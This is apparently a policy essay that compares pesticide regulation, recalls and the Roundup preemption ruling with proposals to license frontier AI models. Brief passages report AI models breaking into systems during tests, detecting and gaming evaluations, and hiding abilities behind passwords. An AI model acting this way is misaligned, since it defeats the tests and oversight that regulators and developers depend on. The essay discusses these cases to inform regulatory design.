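People quickly come to depend on a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers within days. Some had come to treat it as a companion. OpenAI did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. A hospital that has tested its software with one model would have to test it again with another. Developers usually announce retirements in advance, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, but an emergency order would leave no time for new tests. A regulator could make it easier to withdraw a model that proved dangerous by requiring hospitals and other critical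 services to keep a tested replacement ready.

The American cancellation procedure would be too slow for AI. An 18-month hearing could outlast a model's commercial life, so losing the case might barely affect the developer. Regulators would therefore rely mainly on emergency suspension, and the law would need to specify how much evidence it requires and how soon the developer gets a hearing. The Dacthal case also suggests a simpler power. If a developer missed the deadline for a required test, its permission to offer the model could be suspended automatically until the results arrived. The developer would then no longer gain by being late, and the penalty would be easy to reverse because a hosted service can resume as easily as it stops.

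### Recalling weights

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not get back the ones already on people's computers. In August 2024 the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users uploaded copies.

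AMVAC could hope to collect its weedkiller because the supply was limited and shrank as farmers used it. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and running it does not use it up. A business that has built a product on downloaded weights would also lose money by obeying a recall. It can keep running the weights whatever the developer decides, and may have chosen them partly for that reason. Officials might never know if it ignored the recall.

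An order might still end most ordinary use of the model. Governments could require the large hosting sites to take it down and cloud companies to stop running it, and could forbid businesses to use it. Few people want to search for an illegal file and run it on their own hardware. The order would have the least effect on people planning attacks, who are regulators' main concern and have little reason to comply.

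The order would also need to specify which versions of the model it covered. Users of a popular open model may publish thousands of modified versions, some with new names and some merged with other models. Banning only the original would leave these available, but banning everything derived from it could remove harmless tools, such as a small translation program, that no longer had the dangerous ability. Officials would have to test the most widely used versions separately while people continued to make new ones.

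## Whether approval protects the seller from lawsuits

Taking a product off the market does not compensate the people it has already injured. In the United States, they usually have to sue the company under state law. If EPA has approved the product, the company may argue that experts have already judged it and a jury should not overrule them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court accepted a version of that argument, holding that federal pesticide law preempts, or overrides, the main state-law claim in the Roundup lawsuits.

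### What lawsuits can find, and what juries cannot settle

Someone who sues a company can demand its internal records and question its staff under oath. Lawyers for Roundup users obtained the emails about ghostwriting this way, before the retraction of a much-cited glyphosate review. EPA's data requirements cover studies, so those emails would not have appeared in a dossier. Lawsuits can also make a company pay for harm that a regulator has played down. In 2020, while EPA was still treating reports of dicamba damage as allegations, a Missouri jury awarded a peach grower $265 million over drift, which the judge later cut to $75 million.

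Juries are worse at settling whether a chemical causes cancer. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that only about two dozen Roundup cases have reached a jury. Some juries sided with Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, and one in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion, though the evidence about glyphosate varied far less between trials.

The legal test also fits this kind of harm badly. A civil court asks whether the product more likely than not caused this person's illness. Suppose heavy users of glyphosate get lymphoma at 1.41 times the normal rate, as the 2019 analysis by Zhang and colleagues found. Of every 141 heavy users with the disease, 100 would have had it anyway and 41 would have it because of the weedkiller. The chance that glyphosate caused any one case is 41/141, or 29 percent, so on those figures alone all 141 should lose and the company would pay nothing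 for the 41 illnesses it caused. If juries were persuaded anyway, it might pay for all 141. A regulator can act to prevent the 41 cases without knowing which ones they are.

### The rule on labels, and *Bates v. Dow*

FIFRA allows a state to restrict or ban a pesticide, but not to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. California could therefore prohibit chlorpyrifos, but could not have required an extra sentence on its label.

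In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court considered how this rule affects lawsuits. Texas peanut farmers had sprayed a new Dow weedkiller, Strongarm, whose label recommended it wherever peanuts were grown. In their alkaline soil, it stunted the peanuts and didn't kill the weeds. EPA had not checked whether Strongarm worked. Dow changed the label for the next season to warn against using Strongarm on such soil.

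The Court let most of the farmers' claims go ahead. Claims that a product was badly designed, carelessly tested or wrongly made could proceed because they set no requirements for its label. Claims about missing warnings do set such requirements, but the Court said they could still proceed if the state's rule matched FIFRA's own ban on "misbranding", which covers labels that are false or lack necessary warnings. It sent those claims back to the lower courts to decide whether the rules matched.

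When Roundup users began to sue, judges disagreed about what *Bates* meant for a label that EPA had reviewed for safety. Two federal appeals courts allowed claims that Roundup should have carried a cancer warning, and a third held that FIFRA barred them.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, saying that about 20 years of using Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned him of the risk. It rejected his claims of defective design and negligence, according to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group. On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the award by seven votes to two.

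The law firm Dechert quotes the main steps of Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion. Both sides accepted that a duty under state injury law counts as a labelling requirement. Before registering a pesticide, EPA decides whether the proposed label contains every necessary warning. The manufacturer must then use that label and may not alter it without EPA's approval. The majority therefore concluded that the approved label is a federal requirement. EPA had not required a cancer warning, so a verdict against Monsanto for leaving one out would impose a different requirement. The Court had reasoned the same way in 2008 about medical devices approved by the FDA.

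Durnell argued that Missouri law and FIFRA both require adequate warnings. The majority replied that this compared them at "far too high a level of generality". He also relied on a FIFRA clause under which registration is no defence to an offence. The majority read the clause as applying only when EPA takes a company to court. It said that Durnell's reading would expose manufacturers to "potentially massive tort liability for doing what EPA required them to ...".

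Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Gorsuch. As Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, she thought the majority had relied on the wrong federal requirement. In her view, the relevant requirement is the continuing ban on misbranding, which a company can violate even while using an approved label. If EPA's approval settled whether a label was misbranded, the Court in *Bates* would have had no reason to send the warning claims back to the lower court.

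The majority has a fair answer to the point about *Bates*. It said that "when it comes to safety claims", registration reflects EPA's considered judgement, whereas EPA had made no judgement about whether Strongarm suited alkaline soil. The dissent's other argument is harder to dismiss. Jackson believed federal law let Monsanto add a cancer warning without first getting EPA's approval. If she was right, Monsanto could have satisfied both a jury and EPA, and much of the unfairness that troubled the majority disappears.

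### The claims that survive

*Durnell* concerns labels, so an injured person can still sue on other grounds:

| Claim | What the injured person alleges | Position after *Durnell* |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | The label lacked a safety warning that EPA had not required | Barred |
| Defective design | The product was unreasonably dangerous as formulated | Open |
| Defective manufacture | Something went wrong in making it, such as contamination | Open |
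| Negligence | The company was careless, for example in testing | Open, unless the complaint is really about the label |
| Fraud or misleading advertising | The company deceived buyers | Open for statements made elsewhere than on the label |

Plaintiffs' lawyers say they will use these. One told the Daily Journal, in *Roundup ruling fuels fears of broader shield for manufacturers*, that many states treat a failure to test a product as a design defect, so juries can still hear the same evidence. But Durnell's jury rejected the design and negligence claims. In October 2026, in the first Roundup verdict after the ruling, another Missouri jury found for Bayer on design, negligence and fraud. Two verdicts are limited evidence, but they suggest that the Court removed the claim most likely to win.

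The boundary between the claims FIFRA preempts and those it allows is also unsettled. In a Californian case, Monsanto argued that FIFRA preempted the design and negligence claims too, because they were in substance complaints that it had not warned users about cancer. If a court agreed, people who say a pesticide made them ill could bring few of the claims listed above.

### The $7.25 billion settlement

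Bayer had been trying to settle the litigation for years. *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (Aidala, 2026) describes an earlier set of agreements, worth $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, to settle more than 100,000 claims. Bayer expected further litigation to cost substantially more, with upwards of 20 trials a year. People kept filing claims, and the total has reached about 200,000.

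In February 2026, before the Supreme Court ruled, Bayer proposed a further nationwide settlement. Judge Timothy Boyer of the St. Louis Circuit Court approved it on November 20. Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years, including $600 million for lawyers. The settlement covers people exposed to Roundup before the February proposal who have non-Hodgkin lymphoma or develop it later. A farm or groundskeeping worker with long exposure who was diagnosed with an aggressive form before age 60 would receive $165,000 on average. Someone diagnosed at 78 or older would receive about $10,000. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer.

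Even the highest average payment is 13 percent of what the jury awarded Durnell. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed the deal, complained that it binds people who are not yet ill for decades and rules out punitive damages, while the product stays on sale. The judge overseeing the federal Roundup cases wrote in an *Order Denying Motion for Injunctive or Declaratory Relief* (2026) that the agreement "raises many substantive and procedural concerns", though he had no authority to block it. But after *Durnell*, many of these people might have received nothing in court, and Boyer thought Bayer might have sought bankruptcy protection if he had refused to approve the deal. He called the payments "fair and adequate".

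### Testing the case for protection

Shielding the seller of an approved product from lawsuits makes sense if the agency has seen the relevant evidence, if it revises its decision in time when new evidence appears, and if having one national rule is worth more than the lawsuits people can no longer bring.

EPA had seen a great deal of evidence on glyphosate but less on Roundup, the mixture that Durnell sprayed, because it does not routinely require long-term studies of finished products. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, says that lawsuits helped reveal that Monsanto knew more about cancer risks than it disclosed. The emails are stronger evidence that Monsanto shaped the published literature than that it hid proof of cancer. A bigger problem is that when the Supreme Court ruled, EPA had still not replaced the cancer conclusion that an appeals court had struck down in 2022.

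The assumption about timing is the weakest. Durnell warned of a lag between new evidence and a new label. The majority answered that FIFRA already provides for monitoring, company reports, petitions from the public and review by the courts, but these can be very slow, as the chlorpyrifos petition was. Western Ag Network's *SCOTUS Blocks State Lawsuits Over Roundup Cancer Warnings* quotes Jackson as writing that lawsuits "can serve as a catalyst", because they encourage manufacturers to keep track of injuries and update their labels. A company must still report new evidence of harm, but it now has less reason to ask for a stronger warning, since the existing label protects it and a new one may reduce sales.

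Corn growers favor uniform rules because they fear that separate labels in 50 states would raise costs and leave farmers with fewer products, according to the High Plains Journal article *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*. Separate labels would be a real nuisance, but Monsanto kept selling Roundup under federally approved labels while users sued for more than a decade, because juries award damages and do not write labels. The larger threat to farmers was that the damages would drive Roundup off the market, which Bayer did contemplate. On the other side, FIFRA itself gives injured people no right to compensation, as the Court had acknowledged in *Bates*, so someone who loses the state claim may have nothing to replace it.

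Congress could make that trade openly, but it has been reluctant to. Danas, Clarkson and colleagues, in a brief for Senator Cory Booker, told the Court that Monsanto was asking for something Congress had repeatedly declined to enact. In April 2026 the House voted to remove a provision on pesticide lawsuits from its farm bill. This record is weak evidence of what Congress meant when it wrote the labelling rule decades earlier, which was the question before the Court, but it suggests that the policy lacks a secure majority.

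### State law in the AI bills

SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave stronger state AI laws in place, while Anthropic's leaked draft and the stalled Senate draft would override at least some of them. In return, the Senate draft's duty of care would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, as Stan reports. The commerce secretary might have been able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It is unclear from either account whether an injured person could have sued a developer for breaking that duty. A duty that only the government could enforce might make companies more careful but would not compensate anybody.

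*Durnell* makes the wording of such bills more important. A clause that stopped states from imposing "requirements" on AI models could block injury lawsuits as well as statutes like California's, because the Court treats duties under injury law as requirements. If Congress wants to replace state safety rules but keep claims for compensation, it should say so in the bill. A bill with no clause on state law would not fully protect those claims either, because federal law can override a state duty when a company cannot obey both. The Court left open whether such a conflict would also have defeated Durnell's claim.

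### Whether a licence should protect an AI developer

The best argument for protection is the one that persuaded the majority in *Durnell*. If a regulator licensed a model with a particular set of filters and forbade the developer to change them without a new review, a jury should not punish the developer for failing to add another filter. Developers might also be more willing to submit to testing if a licence gave them some legal certainty.

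But this argument applies only to what the licence forbids the developer to change. If the licence sets minimum safeguards and lets the developer add more, a jury can find, without contradicting the regulator, that the developer should have done so. A hosted model is easy to update, so a licensing law would have little reason to forbid improvements.

A licensing review might also not cover the kind of injury at issue in a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, and introduced parental controls the following month. A review limited to catastrophic risks, as under FRONTIER, could pass a model without examining how it talks to a distressed teenager, so it would be odd if the resulting licence defeated the parents' claim.

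Lawsuits are a poor substitute for licensing when the potential harm is very large. If a model helped someone carry out an attack that did more damage than its developer was worth, the developer could not pay for it all, so the threat of being sued would deter the developer less than the harm would justify. A government has to act before disasters of that kind happen.

Congress could give limited protection, covering only the dangers the regulator had examined and only if the developer had disclosed everything it knew. Michigan passed a similar law in the mid-1990s that barred most lawsuits over FDA-approved drugs unless the company had deceived the agency. A federal appeals court later limited that exception largely to cases in which the FDA itself had found the deception, which made it very hard to use, and Michigan repealed the law in 2023. An AI law with such an exception would have to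 let courts examine the developer's records for themselves.

A compensation fund could also replace the lawsuits that approval blocks. Since 1988, a tax on each dose of vaccine in the United States has paid for compensation, and people with listed injuries do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. In exchange, manufacturers are largely protected from lawsuits. This works because doctors know roughly which injuries vaccines can cause and how soon they appear. Nobody could yet write such a list for AI, so the fund's administrators would have to judge many claims one by one, much as a court does.

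## The argument for licensing AI this way, premise by premise

Under a pesticide-style licence for AI, a developer would have to show that its model was safe enough before releasing it, and the regulator would examine the model again later. The argument for such a licence has five premises:

1. Some serious harms from AI may surface only after a model's release.
2. Developers lack sufficient reason to look for those harms themselves.
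3. Tests before release find enough of them to justify keeping a model off the market until it passes.
4. Re-review finds much of the rest in time to act.
5. The harm this prevents outweighs the cost of delay.

If all five premises hold, governments should license frontier models. Premises 1 and 3 are in tension, because the more harms surface only after release, the fewer a test before release can find. The argument therefore works only if most serious harms either show up in tests or develop slowly enough for re-review to catch them. It doesn't cover harms that tests miss and that then happen all at once.

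Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out the assumptions behind this kind of system, which they call approval regulation. A company must run tests before it can go further, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether it may. They argue that this works for medicines because the regulator can identify the product and the company, knows roughly which harms to look for, and can see whether the company has done the tests. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, but think it could in the future.

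### Harm after release and before it

There is good evidence that AI models can do unexpected harm once in use, partly because a model, unlike a pesticide molecule, can change after release. Customers retrain it on their own data, or build software around it that gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a task. Carpenter and Ezell point out that anyone from developer to user can alter the risk in this way. A regulator with good evidence about the original model may therefore have none about the version that causes harm.

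Some harm also comes before release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Carpenter and Ezell contrast this with medicine, where a drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and is unlikely to be stolen and used. An unreleased AI model is worth stealing, and a company that could not sell a powerful model could still use it to write software or design the next one. A licence that applied only at release might even encourage this, since the company would have the model to itself while everyone else waited.

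Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, proposes starting much earlier. The scheme copies the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and an imaginary Federal AI Administration would run it:

| Phase | What the developer does | What it needs in order to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Discusses the design with the regulator | A report of the computation it plans to use; only models above 10²⁶ operations continue |
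| Before training | Describes the model, predicts its abilities at set points in training, and secures the data centres | Authorisation to train |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model against its predictions | An agreed list of safety requirements, a test plan and a finished model |
| Testing | Runs the agreed tests, some of which the regulator repeats | A licence that says where and how it may use the model |
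| After release | Tests the model periodically, reports incidents and admits inspectors | Nothing further, unless the regulator suspends or revokes the licence |

The predictions are the most original part. If a model turned out much more capable than its developer had forecast, the developer would have to revise the forecast, and the regulator could halt training. Pesticide law has no such check on whether a company understands what it is making. This check is also a sensible response to harm before release, because a developer whose models keep exceeding its forecasts should probably not go on to a larger one.

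Internal use would need permission too, but the regulator might not find out if a developer copied the finished model and let its engineers use it. Of 13 possible problems with the scheme, Salvador grades five as "deep", rather than "shallow" or "blurry", and secret internal use is one of them. The main proposed remedy is to protect and reward employees who report it. This has worked elsewhere. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests, and regulators learned the truth from an employee who defied instructions, though only after the cars were on the road.

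The threshold for entering the scheme has become outdated, since most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it and would have left the process after the planning phase. Salvador foresaw this and listed it as another deep problem.

### Whether developers have enough reason to look

Buyers of pesticides give manufacturers little reason to look for harm. Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo's *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry* cites an estimate that farmers' choices respond about 20 times as strongly to how well a pesticide works as to its effects on users' safety or on water. AI companies' customers probably behave similarly when a model's dangers fall mainly on other people. Competition also discourages companies from looking for harm. Salvador cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI had pushed its safety team to hurry through tests to meet a launch date.

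Developers have some reason to look for problems with their own models. They fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and many of their employees worry about the technology. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for break-ins by its own models and published what it found, though no law required this. This is evidence against the crudest version of premise 2, but weaker evidence about what the same company would do if it were short of money or losing to a rival. A licensing law also has to work for the least careful developer.

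Supporters of approval say that it makes companies want to know more about their products. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws on the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A rich company can treat a fine as a business expense, but it cannot sell a drug without permission. In Carpenter and Ezell's explanation, a company does more tests because the regulator asks for more proof than the company would have wanted for itself. A company with other products on the way also wants the regulator to trust it. That incentive should be strong in AI, where the newest models bring in much of the money and a developer may need several approvals a year.

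Government could get some of this knowledge without the power to refuse a license. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report certain test results to the government, which does not hold up a launch. But the case of clothianidin suggests that a developer free to launch regardless would lose nothing by reporting late. Bayer was already selling the insecticide, so it lost nothing when it delivered its bee study late.

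Even under a strict licence, companies mainly produce the evidence that the regulator asks for. AI Now criticizes AI policy for concentrating on safety and neglecting whether products work as promised. It wants evidence of benefits as well, because regulators can't weigh risks against benefits that nobody has measured. Farmers can see whether a weedkiller works, but it is harder to tell whether an AI tutor has taught a child anything.

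Approval also gives the developer a new reason not to test for harms, because a bad result could lose it the licence that good results helped it win. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for harms that come to light after approval, and the regulator would have to order tests for those harms or pay for its own.

### Whether tests can justify a gate

The regulator would first have to decide what it was licensing. Everyone who takes a drug takes the same molecule, so doctors can pool their experience from thousands of patients. With AI, the licence could cover the bare model, the model with its filters, or the whole service with its connections to other software. Carpenter and Ezell note that critics have found existing legal definitions too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. A vague definition also makes it harder to learn from accidents, because nobody can be sure which other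 models share the fault.

Salvador would license a model for stated conditions of use, much as EPA approves a pesticide for particular crops. A license could let a developer offer a model on its website but not publish its weights. If the developer later retrained the model to fix a weakness, it would notify the regulator and might have to repeat some tests while the model stayed in service. This approach seems workable for hosted models but not for models whose weights have been released.

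The greater difficulty is knowing what to test for. Ideally, regulators would have tests as exact as those for aircraft. An airliner's emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and an inspector can check that with a light meter and a clock. Drug regulators cannot be so exact, but they know that many drugs can harm the liver, how to measure the damage, and roughly how often it becomes more serious. AI evaluators have few such measures and no equivalent of a dose.

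Carpenter and Ezell distinguish between not knowing how likely each possible harm is and not knowing all the harms that are possible. Tests help with the harms people have listed, which tend to be ones that have already happened. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests on the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. An AI model could likewise pass every test and still cause a disaster that nobody had listed.

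Salvador replies that the regulator could begin with broad principles and write more exact rules as it gained experience. It could ask developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which does not require a precise probability. It could also keep some of its own tests private and repeat a sample of the developer's. These are sensible ways to start, but Salvador still rates two problems as deep: writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. Private tests also do not stop a model from behaving differently when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers have trained models to hide an ability until someone enters a password.

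Medicine offers a partial solution. Regulators often approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, without waiting years to see whether patients live longer. Tests of dangerous AI abilities work similarly. An evaluator can check whether a model solves problems that would stop an untrained person from making a virus, without waiting for an attack. Such indirect measures may mislead. Some drugs shrink tumours without prolonging life, and a model that answers laboratory questions well might be of little use to a real attacker. But a regulator can defend relying on an imperfect measure when the outcome it stands in for would be a catastrophe.

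The test's false alarm rate also matters. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 100 models, it will catch four dangerous ones and miss one. It will also flag nine or ten safe models, so about 70 percent of the models it flags will be safe. A regulator using such a test should test flagged models further before refusing them a licence.

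AI Now thinks approval suits applications better than the general models they are built on. A tool that helps a hospital decide which patients to see first has a definite purpose, and a regulator can measure how often it is wrong. A general model has so many uses that nobody can list its possible harms in advance. This argument is persuasive for errors and discrimination, but approving applications does not address a hacker who uses the general model directly. The bills in Congress mostly address dangers of that sort.

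Premise 3 therefore holds only for a few abilities that evaluators can already measure and that could do enormous damage. A licence based on tests of these abilities would be poor evidence that a model was safe in other respects.

### Whether re-review comes in time

Re-review works best on harm that builds up gradually, such as a chatbot's effect on lonely users, because a regulator could notice it and order changes while most of the harm was still avoidable. Re-review could work much better for hosted models than it does for pesticides, because developers of hosted models keep records and can make changes quickly.

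Sudden harm is different because if a model helps somebody release a dangerous virus, the first report may arrive too late to prevent the worst. Carpenter and Ezell generally favour learning from experience, since American drug approval took most of a century to develop. The law of 1906 let the government act against bad medicines only after they were on sale, and Congress did not require companies to show that new drugs were safe until 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to learn from the first disaster.

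The danger from an AI model can also spread beyond the approved product. Thieves may copy the weights, or another company may train its own model on the approved one's answers or reproduce the method used to build it. A pesticide's hazards don't spread to other chemicals in this way. Withdrawing an AI model would leave any copies and imitations running, and the regulator might have no authority over those in other countries.

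Regulators also lose power once a product is on sale. AI Now found that the FDA's ability to act and its rate of success both drop markedly after a drug reaches the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, the makers had completed 26 of them, or 31 percent. The figures cover only one year's drugs, but pesticides show a similar pattern.

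AI developers may cooperate better because they will soon need permission for their next model. Salvador argues that a developer caught cheating could face a slower review next time and lose its place to a rival. This gives the leading companies a strong incentive to comply, but it does little to restrain a developer that has no new model planned, or one that publishes its weights and moves on.

Staff would matter as much as legal powers. Carpenter and Ezell cite banking, where American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022 and receive detailed figures from each bank every quarter. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, but it would need people with much rarer skills. Premise 4 is plausible for slow harms from hosted models if the regulator has those people. For sudden harms and released weights, protection depends almost entirely on the tests before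 release.

### Compared with drugs and aircraft

Many of these difficulties apply to product approval in general. Sellers of pesticides, drugs and aircraft all produce most of the safety evidence, and all have more reason to finish a study before approval than after it. Boeing misled the FAA about a flight-control system on its 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. But crashes are obvious, investigators recover the flight recorders, and the authorities can ground every aircraft of that type, as they did with the MAX. Drug injuries are harder to trace, though the patient chose to take the drug and a doctor knows the dose. Pesticides resemble AI more closely because they can harm people who never chose them and may not know they were exposed. AI also raises three problems that the other products don't. Customers can turn it into something new, it may detect that it is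 being tested, and anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing.

### Whether the benefit exceeds the cost of delay

#### What approval costs

The pesticide industry says that bringing a new active substance to market costs about $300 million and takes about 12 years. Its latest figures are $307 million and 11.4 years, according to Food Industry Network's *Getting new pesticides to market still a long and expensive process*. The consultancy AgbioInvestor produced them for the manufacturers' association CropLife International. AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* gave $301 million and 12.3 years for 2014 to 2019. The manufacturers supply the numbers and use them to argue for faster approval.

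Regulation accounts for only part of the $307 million R&D cost. New England Times' *Armidale regulator's slow approvals slammed* (2026) reports that $133 million of it goes to exploratory research. Companies screen roughly 140,000 compounds for each one that reaches the market, according to Fertilizer Daily's *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M* (2026), and they would have to search for effective chemicals under any law. The remaining $174 million includes field trials and preparation for manufacturing, much of which companies would also do anyway. The total rose by only 2 percent between the two surveys, so it may have fallen after inflation.

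Outsiders can check some individual costs. EPA's *Cost Estimates of Studies Required for Pesticide Registration* (2026) puts a statement of a product's ingredients at $400 and a test of insect repellents at $124,300. Long-term animal studies cost far more. But the price of the tests is probably a smaller burden than the years of sales a company loses while running them.

#### What happened to new pesticides

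Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo, who were economists at the US Department of Agriculture, studied what happened after Congress tightened pesticide law in 1972. Between 1970 and 1989, the share of companies' pesticide research budgets that went on health and environmental tests rose from 14 to 47 percent, and the time needed to develop a product rose from 7 to 11 years. They compared the new pesticides of the mid-1970s with those of the late 1980s:

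| | 1972–76 | 1985–89 |
|---|---|---|
| New pesticides registered | 46 | 30 |
| With chronic toxic effects | 6 | 1 |
| Harmful to fish or wildlife | 18 | 12 |
| With any recorded toxic effect | 27 | 18 |
| Registrations for vegetables and other minor crops | 62 | 15 |

Fewer new pesticides appeared, and farmers who grew minor crops lost the most, but chronic toxicity nearly disappeared from the new products. Other harms did not decline proportionately. About 60 percent of new pesticides had some recorded toxic effect in both periods, and about 40 percent harmed fish or wildlife. Companies may have responded to the expensive long-term health tests by dropping the chemicals most likely to fail them, and changed less in other respects.

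The comparison alone cannot show that regulation was the cause. Sales of weedkillers levelled off in the 1980s, and chemists may have found the easiest products first. The two economists used a statistical model of individual companies to try to separate these influences. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in regulatory costs, or about $1.5 million for each pesticide, reduced the number of more toxic pesticides by 5 percent. They also concluded that regulation reduced the number of new pesticides overall.

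Whether this was a good bargain depends on how many people the less toxic products spared. *Innovation and Regulation in the Pesticide Industry*, in its 1995 working-paper version, estimated that the industry had to spend about $29 million on tests to change the toxicity of one new pesticide. Economists at the time commonly valued a life at $3 million to $7 million, so the tests were worth their cost if each safer pesticide prevented between four and ten deaths, not counting the products that companies never developed. A safer pesticide that thousands of farmworkers handle for decades could quite possibly prevent that many, but nobody has counted. However, one analysis of EPA's decisions on cancer-causing pesticides found that the agency was in effect willing to impose costs of $35 million to prevent one cancer case among the people who apply them, well above those values of a life.

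EPA registered one new pesticide in 1977 and none in 1978. Congress created conditional approval in 1978, and the agency registered nine new pesticides in 1979. A law that required approval for AI systems before a new regulator had settled its standards could similarly stop releases altogether, and Congress might then loosen the law in a hurry.

#### Old products and new ones

Requiring approval before sale favours products already on the market. A new pesticide has to meet current standards before its first sale, while an older and possibly more dangerous one stays on sale until the regulator reviews it. Approval also costs money, and Growing Produce's *The Growing Crop Protection Challenge of Active Ingredient Development* reports that many companies respond to that cost by reformulating old pesticides. If newer products tend to be safer, strict approval requirements can keep farmers using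 less safe ones.

This objection only partly applies to AI. Newer models are usually more capable and therefore more dangerous in the wrong hands, so delaying them is less likely to backfire than delaying a milder insecticide. But a new model may also have better safeguards than the one it replaces, and if it has to wait six months for a licence, customers will keep using the older model, with its weaker safeguards, until then. EPA reviews some lower-risk pesticides faster, and an AI regulator could do the same for updates that only strengthen a model's safeguards.

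#### The drug delay argument

Critics of the FDA have long argued that slow approval kills people. In the 1970s the American pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain, where several useful medicines had arrived years earlier. He estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Regulators have a reason to overlook such deaths, because patients who die for lack of a good drug usually never know it existed, while those injured by a bad one can be identified and may appear before Congress.

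Practolol was an awkward example for the critics to single out, because doctors discovered that it could damage patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Other drugs of the same type proved safer and saved many lives, so the critics were right about the type. A regulator cannot know in advance whether a delay will protect patients from a harmful drug or keep a life-saving one from them.

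Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom AI Now quotes, apply the argument to AI and call licensing "a dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". Delay could do harm, because a model good at finding software flaws can help defenders as well as attackers, and one that speeds up medical research could save lives. But AI tests take days or weeks, while drug trials take years, so delay would probably do less harm than the history of drug delay suggests, unless the regulator is badly understaffed. Carpenter and Ezell note that in drug approval, too, most of the cost comes from the experiments and little from the decision itself.

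#### Large incumbents

Approval can also protect big companies from small ones. The number of pesticide companies doing substantial research fell from 33 to 19 between 1972 and 1989. In *Regulation, Innovation, and Market Structure in the U.S. Pesticide Industry*, Ollinger and Fernandez-Cornejo concluded that regulation favours large firms and encourages companies to abandon small markets. But foreign companies more than doubled their share of the American market over the same period, to 43 percent, mostly by bringing in chemicals they had already developed for other countries.

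AI Now supports strong regulation but concedes that the FDA's requirements have reduced competition. It also worries about the fees that fund the agency's reviews, because the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies that pay them. It is easy to be suspicious of AI licensing too, because OpenAI and Microsoft were among its early advocates.

Salvador rates the burden on small firms as a shallow problem and suggests subsidies. This is reasonable for frontier models, because training costs keep most small firms out anyway. If tests cost $20 million, they would add 2 percent to a $1 billion training run. But as training becomes cheaper, the same tests would add 20 percent to a $100 million run, which would be much harder on a newcomer than on an established company with a compliance department.

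As a partial remedy, pesticide law lets a company that wants to sell a copy of an older pesticide rely on the original maker's studies, instead of repeating them, if it pays compensation. A small AI company that adapted a licensed model could likewise cite the original developer's tests and add only those that its changes made necessary. But if the original developer could charge whatever it liked for its test results, it could keep competitors out.

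#### Open-weight models close behind

The best models with downloadable weights are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. This affects premise 5 more than any of the drawbacks above, because it limits how much harm a refusal can prevent. If a regulator blocks a dangerous model and an equally capable one can be downloaded three months later, the refusal has delayed the danger by only three months.

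For a rough calculation, suppose that a dangerous model would cause $100 billion of damage, spread evenly over two years, and that a licensing review has a 50 percent chance of catching it. The review delays every model by two months, which costs the public $1 billion a month, and the tests cost $50 million. These numbers are invented, and it might not be possible to put a sensible dollar figure on a real disaster.

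| | No equal model elsewhere | Equal open model after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that a refusal prevents | $100 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Cost of reviewing one model | $2.05 billion | $2.05 billion |
| Chance of danger at which review pays for itself | 4 percent | 33 percent |

In the second case, the review would be worth its cost only if at least a third of new models were dangerous. If the review took only two weeks, its cost would fall to about $550 million, and it would be worth doing if at least 9 percent of models were dangerous.

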